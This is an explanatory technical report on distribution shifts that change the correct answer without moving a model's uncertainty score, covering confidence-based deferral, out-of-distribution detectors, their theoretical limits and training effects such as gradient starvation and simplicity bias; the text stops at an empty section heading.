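# Distribution shifts that matter to people but leave a model's uncertainty unchanged

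## What it means for a shift to matter to people and not to the model

Developers train a machine-learning model on one set of examples and then deploy it on others. Any difference between the two sets is a distribution shift. Many shifts are harmless, and engineers can catch many of the harmful ones because the model's confidence drops. Shifts that change the right answer without changing the model's measured uncertainty are harder to catch.

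Suppose developers train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, to tell cats from dogs. Every cat in the training photographs is black and every dog is white, and the classifier learns to sort them by colour. In deployment, it labels a photograph of a white cat "dog", with the same confidence as for any white dog. A person would see a cat, and a person who knew the training photographs would also notice that none of them showed a white cat.

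A neural network turns a photograph into a list of numbers called a representation, usually the activations of a late layer, and computes its answer from that list. If the representation retains only colour, a white cat and a white dog get nearly the same list, so the network gives them nearly the same answer with nearly the same confidence.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes the same case with the colours swapped. A model trained on black dogs and white or brown cats labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. Nose shape and whiskers would also have distinguished the animals, but a model doesn't have to use them when colour alone separates the training examples. The paper calls such confident mistakes "unknown unknowns" and low-confidence mistakes "known unknowns".

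Real networks behave partly like the idealised classifier in the example. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) took a public set of cat and dog photographs from Kaggle, a competition site, and sorted them by hand into bright and dark animals to test for this fault. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, trained an image network on dark cats and light dogs. It labelled 93.92% of test pictures correctly when the colours followed the training pattern and 45.78% when they were reversed. A network that used only colour would have scored about 6% on the reversed pictures, so this one had also learned something else. Still, when Penzel and Denzler used an image-editing model to darken a single animal's fur step by step, the network's answer flipped. Darkening the background did not flip it, and a network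 trained on animals of all colours kept its answer in both tests.

### Kinds of shift

Researchers usually sort shifts by what changes. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A semantic shift introduces new classes or changes which label is correct. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that can only output "car" or "truck" and receives a picture of a dog.

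Authors use different terms for types of shift. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, classes unseen classes as "feature shift", used there as a synonym for covariate shift. Many authors also use a separate term, concept shift, for cases where the inputs look the same but their labels change. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives an everyday example of a changed answer. A language model whose training ended before 2023 may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team Messi plays for.

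The white cat is a covariate shift if we go by what a cat is, because a familiar class appears in a new colour. But the classifier uses colour, and the correct label for white animals has changed from "dog" to "cat", which makes the shift semantic. Whether a shift will cause trouble depends on which features people use and which the model uses, so the usual distinction between covariate and semantic shifts does not settle it.

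### Acting when confident and asking when not

The common safety plan for deployed models is to let the system act when its confidence is high and hand the case to a person when it is low. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970. In this approach, called selective prediction, the model outputs an answer with a confidence score, and the system withholds answers that score below a threshold. Valdenegro-Toro writes that a model should in effect answer "I don't know" to a request it cannot handle. The plan has since spread to AI agents in companies, where *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates the agent together with the human reviewers who take over its doubtful cases.

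An uncertainty score is any number that engineers compute from a model's outputs or representation to decide whether to raise an alarm. A detector is a score combined with a threshold.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that asking for help in unfamiliar situations can work even when some mistakes are irreversible. The agent records situations in which a mentor showed it what to do. Before acting, it computes the distance from the present situation to the nearest recorded one where the mentor chose the action it is considering. If the distance is small, it acts, and otherwise it asks for help. As the time horizon grows, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

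The proof rests on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Here s is the current situation, s′ is another situation, π(s) is the action the mentor would take in s, μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a fixed constant. If the agent takes the action the mentor would take in a similar situation, the resulting increase in the probability of catastrophe is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

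Whether the assumption holds then depends on how one measures distance. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that recorded size as a single number could violate the assumption, and a better encoding would have to place the two spots far apart.

The white cat badly violates local generalization. If distances are measured in the colour classifier's representation and a wrong label counts as a catastrophe, the label "cat" scores 1 and the label borrowed from the nearest white dog scores 0, so the left side of the inequality is 1. The distance on the right is zero or close to it, so no reasonable L satisfies the inequality. Plaut and colleagues require only that the agent can compute nearest distances under a good encoding, not that it holds the encoding explicitly, and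 they grant that even this is "far from trivial". They also note that without local generalization, no algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe.

The plan assumes that what is new to people is also new to the model. Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores don't justify this assumption. A score based on features measures how far an input's representation lies from those of the training data. A score based on outputs measures uncertainty among the labels the model already has. Both often correlate with newness, but neither is the same thing as newness.

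The plan failed in a test on satellite imagery. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a representation), then added simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur to the test images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.15, but confidence did not fall to match. Withholding the least confident tenth of the answers, which helps on clean images, no longer helped.

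The encoders trained on satellite and aerial images changed their representations less when images were corrupted than those trained on ordinary photographs. The similarity between representations of clean and corrupted images averaged about 0.82 for the first group and 0.61 for the second, where 1 means full similarity. The first group also had a higher share of confident errors on inputs that had drifted far (14% against 6%). This is a correlation across a small set of encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its representations also changed little. A representation that barely changes makes a missed alarm more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Cloud is also a borderline case, because it hides the answer more than it changes it. Still, where a person could no longer make out the ground, the right action would be to wait for a clearer picture.

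An agent can also ask for help too late. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports that an agent playing the video game CoinRun mostly asked for help after its mistake.

### Four combinations

A human-relevant shift is a distribution shift after which the answer or action people would judge right no longer fits the pattern in the training data. In the colour classifier's training data, for example, every white animal was a dog, so a white cat breaks the pattern. Sometimes people have not yet settled what the right answer is. A detector misses such a shift if its scores on the new inputs stay in the same range as its scores on ordinary ones, so that no useful threshold separates them. Whether this happens depends on both the detector and the shift. The colour classifier's confidence does not drop for a white cat, but it may well drop for a grey one.

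A shift can matter to people, change the model's uncertainty score, do both, or do neither. For example, a supermarket scale might recognise fruit by camera and call an assistant when its confidence is low.

| | The score moves | The score stays put |
|---|---|---|
| **It matters to people** | The shop starts to sell dragon fruit, which resembles nothing in the training pictures. The scale calls an assistant. | The shop starts to sell nashi pears, as round and brown as its russet apples. The scale charges for apples. |
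| **It does not matter to people** | New lamps give the apples a bluish tint. The scale calls an assistant, who finds ordinary apples. | A customer lays an apple on its side. The scale charges for an apple. |

The nashi pears and the white cat belong in the same cell, where the right answer changes but the score stays the same. The rest of this report is about that cell. The bluish apples only waste an assistant's time, but they are relevant because a detector sensitive enough to catch the pears may also call an assistant for many apples.

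*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar way to grade detectors. Conventional tests reward a detector for rejecting pictures of new classes and penalise it for rejecting anything from the model's own validation set, including pictures the model gets wrong. Under the paper's proposal, a detector should reject every input on which the model's answer differs from what people expect and keep all others, however odd they look. The paper uses human annotators' labels as a proxy for what people expect.

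The ranking of two detection scores can reverse depending on which images count as normal. Zhu and colleagues compared the simplest score, the model's highest class probability, with another called GradNorm on one standard image network. They measured the share of foreign images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. The simplest score did 27.54% worse than GradNorm when all validation images counted as normal, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

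Their criterion concerns the outcome, whereas a human-relevant shift is a fact about the data, so such a shift can occur without a bad outcome. If a network had somehow learned to recognize ears and whiskers from those black cats, it would label the white cat correctly, and its detector's failure to flag the image would do no harm. The shift causes harm only when the detector's score stays the same and the network's answer is no longer right.

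### Overconfidence and adversarial examples

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. It is overconfident if fewer are right. An overconfident model's confidence is too high, but it may still be lower for mistakes than for correct answers, in which case an engineer can repair the plan by raising the threshold. No threshold or other function of the score can separate the white cat from a white dog, because the model gives both the same score.

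Lehmann and colleagues stress that calibration is also an average over a body of data. A model that gives every input the overall class frequencies is calibrated but useless for picking out errors. The colour classifier could be perfectly calibrated on black cats and white dogs. Recalibrating on familiar data also does little for unfamiliar data. When Lehmann and colleagues rescaled confidences using clean satellite images, the calibration error of the satellite-trained encoders under mid-strength cloud went from 0.400 to 0.403. The two problems do overlap, because the colour classifier is overconfident about white cats, but someone has to check the labels to find that out.

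Adversarial examples are roughly the reverse of the white cat and white dog case, where people find two inputs different but the model's outputs agree. In an adversarial example, someone alters a picture by amounts too small for a person to see, and the model's answer changes.

### Three causes of silence

A detector can be silent about a human-relevant shift for three reasons:

1. The feature is missing from the representation: training did not reward the network for keeping what sets the new input apart, so a white cat and a white dog become the same list of numbers.
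2. The feature is in the representation but the score does not use it: some of the numbers do differ for the white cat, and the score ignores them or swamps them with differences that have no bearing on the matter.
3. The feature is not in the input at all: the photograph, sentence or measurement is just what it would have been before, and only the world around it has changed.

Li and colleagues tested whether detection fails because a model's features lack the necessary information or because the detector's score doesn't use it. They trained a separate classifier on the features of both normal and foreign images, although a real detector wouldn't have the foreign images in advance. When even this classifier could not distinguish a foreign image from normal ones, they counted it as an error that no score based on those features could avoid. Where the classifier succeeded but an ordinary score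 failed, the features contained the information and the score used it poorly.

When a shift depends on a feature outside the input, improving the model's representations or scores will not reveal it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a cough, which suggests a cold in most winters but suggested COVID-19 during the pandemic. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves that if the labelling rule changes while the distribution of images stays the same, every statistic computed from unlabelled images has the same distribution under both rules. No method that uses only those images can therefore determine which rule is in force. The proof does not cover methods that use other information, such as a notice that the rule has changed or a few newly labelled examples.

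## How detectors score an input, and when the score cannot change

A classifier turns an input x into a representation h, then h into one number per class (the logits, z₁ to z_K), and then the logits into probabilities. An uncertainty score can use any of these stages. Each stage is a function of the one before, so two inputs with the same values at one stage also have the same values at every later stage.

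Papers differ on whether a high score means "normal" or "unusual". In the formulas below, a high score means "unusual", and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

### Scores computed from the output

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest score uses only the largest of them, the maximum softmax probability:

s = 1 − max_k p_k

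*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a classifier's highest softmax probability as a starting point for others to beat. The paper does not treat this probability as a reliable measure of confidence. In one test, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But a detector only needs to rank inputs, and real digits mostly got even higher confidence, so the score still ranked a noise image as more unusual than a digit about 90% of the time.

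Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have the same share. With two classes, entropy ranks inputs in the same order as the maximum probability. With more classes the rankings can differ, but Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a score closely related to entropy and got very similar results.

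Both scores depend only on the differences between logits. If every logit rises by 5, no probability changes. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

E = −T log Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. Large logits give low energy, and higher energy means a more unusual input, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also states. The lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro mistakenly reverse this direction. Liu, Owens and colleagues compare two pictures on a network that classifies small photographs of animals and vehicles. One comes from the network's test set and the other shows a house number. The network's confidence is 1.0 for the first and 0.99 for the second, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

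"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. This seems to be a tendency rather than a guarantee, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. Adding a constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, the same.

### Distance and disagreement

Other scores go back a stage and use the representation directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the representations of each class's training examples to get a class mean μ_c. They then estimate one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much the representations vary around those means and which features vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the new input to the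 nearest class mean:

s = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

A deviation counts more toward the score in directions where training examples vary less. The score can therefore reflect an unusual combination of two features even when each feature's value is ordinary on its own.

Ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starts and compare their predictions p₁ to p_M:

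disagreement = H(average of the p_m) − average of the H(p_m)

An ensemble's disagreement is the entropy of its average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. If every member predicts 50% cat and 50% dog, both terms are high and equal, so the disagreement is zero. If half the members assign nearly all probability to cat and the other half to dog, the average prediction is still 50:50, but each member's entropy is near zero, so the disagreement is large.

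Running an ensemble takes several times as much computation as running one network. Distance from the training data in the representation takes less computation and can be used instead. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives a reason to think it measures something similar. An input far from the training data is no longer far once it is added to that data, just as epistemic uncertainty should fall when a model sees more examples.

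### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually set the threshold from ordinary data alone, because they do not have the foreign inputs in advance. They score some ordinary inputs that the model did not train on and put the threshold at the value below which 95% of the scores fall. About 5% of ordinary inputs will then raise a false alarm, so if a system handles 10,000 ordinary photographs a day, a person has to look at about 500 of them. This procedure sets the false alarm rate but does not determine how many foreign inputs the detector will catch.

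Researchers then test the detector on collections of foreign inputs. Zhu and colleagues used FPR@95, the share of foreign inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. AUROC is the probability that a random foreign input gets a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### When the score cannot change

Suppose two inputs x and x′ have the same representation, h(x) = h(x′). Any score computed from the representation has the form s(x) = g(h(x)) for some function g. Then

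s(x) = g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)) = s(x′)

The proof holds for any g, so using a more elaborate score or fitting g to examples of foreign inputs does not help. It also covers the maximum probability, entropy and energy because, as Li and colleagues point out, the logits are a function of the representation.

Two real inputs rarely produce exactly the same logits or features. But if no logit differs by more than δ, the energy differs by at most δ, so energy barely separates inputs with nearly equal logits. Mahalanobis distance can change a lot even when the features are close, because it magnifies small differences in directions where the training examples barely vary.

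The argument extends from pairs of inputs to whole distributions. Let P be the distribution of representations for normal inputs and Q the distribution after a shift. The threshold marks out some set A of representations that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is P(A), and the true alarm rate, the share of shifted inputs that raise an alarm, is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is by definition the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one set:

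TV(P, Q) = max_A |Q(A) − P(A)|

The detector's own alarm set is one of the sets over which this maximum runs, so

true alarm rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the total variation (TV) distance is 0.1 and the threshold allows 5% false alarms, the detector catches at most 15% of the shifted inputs. At every threshold, the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by at most TV, so the AUROC is at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, or 0.595 here.

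Suppose the colour classifier from the previous section was trained on half black cats and half white dogs, and is then used at an animal shelter where half the animals are white cats and half are black dogs. If the representation holds only colour, P and Q are identical and their distance is zero, so every detector flags the new animals at exactly its false-alarm rate.

In a shelter with only white cats, the distance is 0.5. A detector can reach the bound by raising an alarm at every white animal, but half of the ordinary animals would also set it off. A monitor that counted colours over a whole day would do much better, because it would find no black animals. In the shelter with both white cats and black dogs, even the daily count would look normal.

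Engineers sometimes transform a trained network's features before scoring them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2025) derives such transformations from a loss that rewards a large gap between the normal and foreign feature distributions. Transforming the features cannot increase the total variation distance between these distributions, because any alarm set on the new features corresponds to one on the old ones. At most, it can help a simple score get closer to the bound.

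The bound applies to the layers that the score uses, and two inputs that match in the last layer may still differ in an earlier one. Lee and colleagues also compute their distance at several layers and add the results with learned weights. For some foreign datasets, the early layers separated the images better than the last. *Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike and colleagues, 2021) uses the whole network. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it computes how strongly an input activates every connection, keeps the strongest connections that still link all the units, and compares their strengths with the average for training examples that got the same answer. Such a score might separate a white cat from a white dog if shape survives in the early layers. But those layers also respond to the background, the lighting and the animal's pose, so the score can change with these too.

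### The cats and dogs in numbers

An example with two features shows the difference between a feature that is missing and one that is present but does not affect the score. Let x₁ be colour (1 for white, −1 for black) and x₂ be shape (1 for a dog's, −1 for a cat's). Fur and build vary from animal to animal, and we assume that over the training data each feature has mean 0, variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 with the other. A white dog is at (1, 1) and a white cat is at (1, −1). The classifier has learned a logit of 4·x₁ for "dog" and a constant logit of 0 for "cat".

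| Score | White dog (1, 1) | White cat (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Energy | −4.02 | −4.02 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, colour only | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, colour and shape | 1.05 | 20 |
| The same with 500 irrelevant features added | about 501, give or take 32 | about 520, give or take 32 |
| Disagreement of five members that use colour only | 0.005 | 0.005 |
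| Disagreement when one of the five uses shape | 0.003 | 0.41 |

The first three scores depend only on the logit, 4·x₁, which is 4 for both animals. The classifier therefore gives each animal a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982 of being a dog. Even if the representation retains information about the animals' shape, these scores can't reflect it.

The Mahalanobis distances in the table use one mean for all the animals, where Lee and colleagues use one per class, to keep the arithmetic short. With a correlation of 0.9 the formula becomes

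s = (x₁² − 1.8·x₁·x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

which gives 0.2/0.19 for the white dog and 3.8/0.19 for the white cat. White fur is ordinary and a cat's shape is ordinary, but the training data hardly ever combine them. If the features follow a normal distribution, the 95% threshold is about 6, so the white cat raises an alarm and the white dog does not. On colour alone, both animals have a distance of 1.

We now add 500 more features, such as the background and the lighting, that vary independently with variance 1 and are unrelated to the species. Each adds a squared value that averages 1, so together they add 500 on average, with a standard deviation of √1000, or about 32. The white cat's score is still about 19 higher than the white dog's, but that is now only 0.6 of a standard deviation. The 95% threshold rises to about 555. The detector flags about 13% of white cats, against 5% of ordinary animals,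 and the AUROC falls from almost 1 to about 0.66.

Shape is still represented as well as before, so anyone who knew that it mattered could drop the other 500 features and recover the old detector. When Li and colleagues used foreign images to select the most useful components of real networks' representations, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But components selected for one kind of foreign image made the detector worse at finding other kinds, so an engineer would need to know in advance what to look for.

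The same example suggests some caution about how Li and colleagues estimate what the features contain. They train a linear classifier, which adds up the features with fixed weights, to tell normal from foreign features. If ordinary animals sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the reversed ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no weighted sum does better than chance, although the Mahalanobis distance separates them perfectly. A linear classifier is more likely to succeed with hundreds of features than with two, but its error rate is still only an upper limit on the error that no score could avoid.

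Suppose the logits of the ensemble's five members are 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 times x₁. The members differ a little in how sure they are, so their disagreement is slightly above zero, but it is the same for both animals because none of them uses shape. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that when all members make the same mistake, the ensemble makes it too. If the fifth member's logit is 4·x₂ instead, that member classifies the white cat as a cat, and the disagreement about it rises from 0.005 to 0.41. Ordinary training may never produce such a member, and a later section covers methods that deliberately train members to disagree.

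Li and colleagues further object to epistemic uncertainty because, with enough training data, all plausible models converge on one and their disagreement disappears everywhere, including on foreign inputs. They show this with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, where detection got worse as the training set grew, though they estimated uncertainty in the last layer only. The argument assumes that more data would settle which model is right. If every cat in the training data were black and every dog white, even unlimited such data would fit a colour rule and a shape rule equally well. An ideal ensemble would contain both rules and would still disagree about white cats, however much of this data it had. A real ensemble fails to disagree about them because its members all learned the same rule.

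### Networks that keep different inputs apart

In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) study feature collapse, in which a network maps foreign inputs to the same place as training examples. They trained a small network to separate two clusters of points in a plane, then checked where it mapped the other points. The network had squashed the plane almost to a line and mapped a point far from both clusters onto one of them.

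Collapse within a class is not always harmful. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) mentions work in which the collapsed class means gave directions that separated foreign inputs well. This helps only when the foreign inputs land away from the known classes, so it doesn't help with the white cat, which lands among the white dogs.

One remedy is to train the network so that distances between representations stay roughly proportional to distances between inputs:

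L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Mathematicians call this a bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower bound stops different inputs from collapsing together, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps. The usual way to get it combines two devices. A residual layer outputs its own input plus a correction, f(x) = x + g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales the weights in g so that g stretches distances by at most a chosen factor L. If L is less than 1, then

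‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − L) · ‖x − x′‖

so the layer cannot merge two different inputs. Liu, Padhy and colleagues put a Gaussian process on top, an output layer whose confidence fades as the representation moves away from the training examples. They prove that if foreign data may be as unfavourable as possible, the best prediction outside the familiar region gives every class the same probability.

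The method can work well. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it with photographs of animals and vehicles as normal data and house numbers as foreign data. One detector had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it, and another had 0.876 without it and 0.958 with it. The unconstrained versions used an older kind of network without residual connections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that most of the protection against collapse comes from the residual connections.

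The mathematical guarantee also does not hold for the networks that people use. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function from a larger number of dimensions to a smaller one can be bi-Lipschitz, and image networks nearly always have fewer features than the picture has pixel values. For instance, a linear map from three dimensions to two always flattens some direction completely. Starting from one image, Smith and colleagues took many small steps in directions that left the features almost unchanged, and arrived at a distant image with nearly the same representation. Engineers also often set L between 3 and 6 because it works better in practice, and the inequality above then gives no guarantee.

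On ordinary photographs, the networks did better than this suggests. Smith and colleagues found that the layers mostly preserved differences in the broad pattern of light and dark. Fine detail is more likely to be lost, because a network discards some of it each time it reduces the resolution.

Even if a network perfectly preserved the distances between inputs, those distances need not match how much a change matters to people. Take a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. A stronger lamp that adds 0.1 to every pixel moves the picture a distance of √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10. Swapping a dog's ears for a cat's might change 200 pixels by 0.5 each, a distance of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7. The network's representation would still reflect the change of ears, but the change of lighting would move it farther. A detector that used this representation would have the same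 problem as the one with 500 irrelevant features.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by assuming a distance that already reflects meaningful differences. For two sentences, that distance would measure how much their meanings differ, not how many of their words do. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that spectral normalisation instead corresponds to the ordinary straight-line distance between inputs, and that a good distance for complex data is hard to choose. They also found that these methods detect datasets unlike the training data well, but that their uncertainty tracks the model's errors poorly as images gradually degrade.

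Keeping more information can also make a model worse at its main task. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, a network trained on plain handwritten digits did worse on coloured ones when its design forced it to encode colour.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) requires that inputs with different meanings have different representations. To test this, it proposes leaving part of the data out of training and then checking that the network does not map it onto the representations of the rest. Testing the colour classifier this way would have required first finding some white cats to leave out.

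## Why training drops features that people care about

The colour classifier ignores shape because colour alone gave the right answer for every training photograph. Researchers call colour a shortcut here because it predicts the label in training but is not what people mean by the label. The background of a photograph can be a shortcut, and so can a letter that a hospital prints on its X-rays. Networks learn shortcuts because of what the loss function (the quantity that training reduces) rewards, and because they learn some features sooner than others.

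### How one feature starves another

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss. Take two classes, write the label y as 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let z be the network's logit for "dog". The loss on one photograph is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)), with m = y·z

The margin m is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. Training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of this loss, whose size is

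g = 1 / (1 + e^m)

At the start, the margin m is 0 and g is 0.5. Once m reaches 4.6, g is about 0.01, so the photograph has almost no further influence on any weight. Since g depends only on m, this happens whether colour or shape produced the margin.

Suppose z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is colour (3 for white, −3 for black) and x₂ is shape (1 for a dog's, −1 for a cat's). The larger numbers make colour easier to learn. Every dog is white and every cat is black, both weights start at zero, and training takes very small steps. Colour's weight then grows three times as fast as shape's, and each unit of it adds three times as much to the margin, so colour always supplies nine tenths of the margin. The margin follows m + e^m = 1 + 10t, where t is the length of training. If all the animals were the same grey, only shape would contribute, and the margin would follow m + e^m = 1 + t.

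| Length of training | Slope g, with colour present | Shape's share of the margin, with colour present | Shape's share if all animals are grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 4.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.92 | 6.90 |

When colour is present, the network learns less about shape from a thousand units of training than it would from ten units on grey animals. After ten units with colour, it gives a white dog a 99.0% probability of being a dog and gives a white cat a 97.5% probability of being a dog. Shape affects the score, but by less than the score would vary among ordinary animals.

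*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. It considers a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second. A trained network will not confidently recognise an example that has only the second feature, even though that feature never occurs outside the class. The paper also discusses pictures of cats and dogs that differ in brightness. The network did not learn the whiskers and outlines, which were in the pictures but occurred far less often than the difference in brightness.

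*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. The paper proves that cross-entropy has this effect when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is almost linear in its weights, but the effect also appears in small ordinary networks. In one experiment, a network had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift made a straight line just possible, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and the usual remedies for overfitting did not change this.

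Another experiment in the paper also measured uncertainty. Networks sorted handwritten digits into low and high ones, and the digits' colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images. When the experimenters removed the digits and left only the colour, accuracy was 9.4% and the average entropy of the network's answers was 0.00, meaning that it was completely confident in answers that were almost always wrong. A penalty on large logits raised the entropy on the colour-only images to 0.41 and the accuracy on the complete test images to 68.4%, although the experimenters had tuned the penalty on test data.

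*Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that starvation can also be useful, since ignoring the weaker features may protect the network from overfitting if the dominant one stays reliable in deployment. The loss contains no information about whether it will stay reliable. The next section covers a related analysis of cross-entropy, and a later one describes how agents in games also learn the most salient feature.

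### Simplicity bias

Colour was easier than shape in the example because its numbers were larger. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) instead call a feature simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes by that feature alone.

Shah and colleagues tested networks on images made of two stacked pictures, either a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class. Networks of four standard designs reached 100% accuracy, and swapping the lower halves at random left their logits essentially unchanged. A zero above a truck would therefore get about the same maximum probability, entropy and energy as a zero above a car. One of the same designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn. Shah and colleagues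 note that methods that use logits or softmax probabilities to detect distribution shifts may fail for this reason.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one would be more accurate. Shah and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic dataset in which the simplest feature allowed 95% accuracy and every other feature allowed 100%. The networks used only the simplest feature and scored about 95%, although they reached 100% once the experimenters removed it. Ensembles of independent networks trained on the synthetic data also relied on the simplest feature alone. The previous section's example of an ensemble whose members all use colour is therefore realistic.

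### Many models fit the training data equally well

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. For example, if all the cats in that distribution are black and all the dogs are white, a model that classifies by colour can do as well as one that classifies by shape.

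The coloured digits are different because the most accurate model for their training data had to use colour. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted 80% to 90%. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural conflict between the training data and the intended use. One of their examples is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

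One study of underspecification trained 50 copies of a standard image network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on altered ones. Pixelation does not change what a photograph shows, so this is not a human-relevant shift, but the result shows that models with nearly the same accuracy on an ordinary test can differ much more on other inputs.

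Pairs of ImageNet networks trained from different random seeds disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and on 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. An ensemble of these networks would therefore have disagreed more on the unusual photographs, unlike in the tests by Shah and colleagues. This is probably because the seed determined some of what the ImageNet networks learned. When one feature is much simpler than the rest, networks learn that feature whatever the seed, so the ensemble's members agree.

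The seed can also affect whether a model's confidence is reliable. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two had nearly the same calibration on each of the four camera types in the training data, but markedly different calibration on a fifth type. A hospital with the fifth type could not have used the standard test to decide which model's confidence to trust.

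### Chest drains and hospital markers

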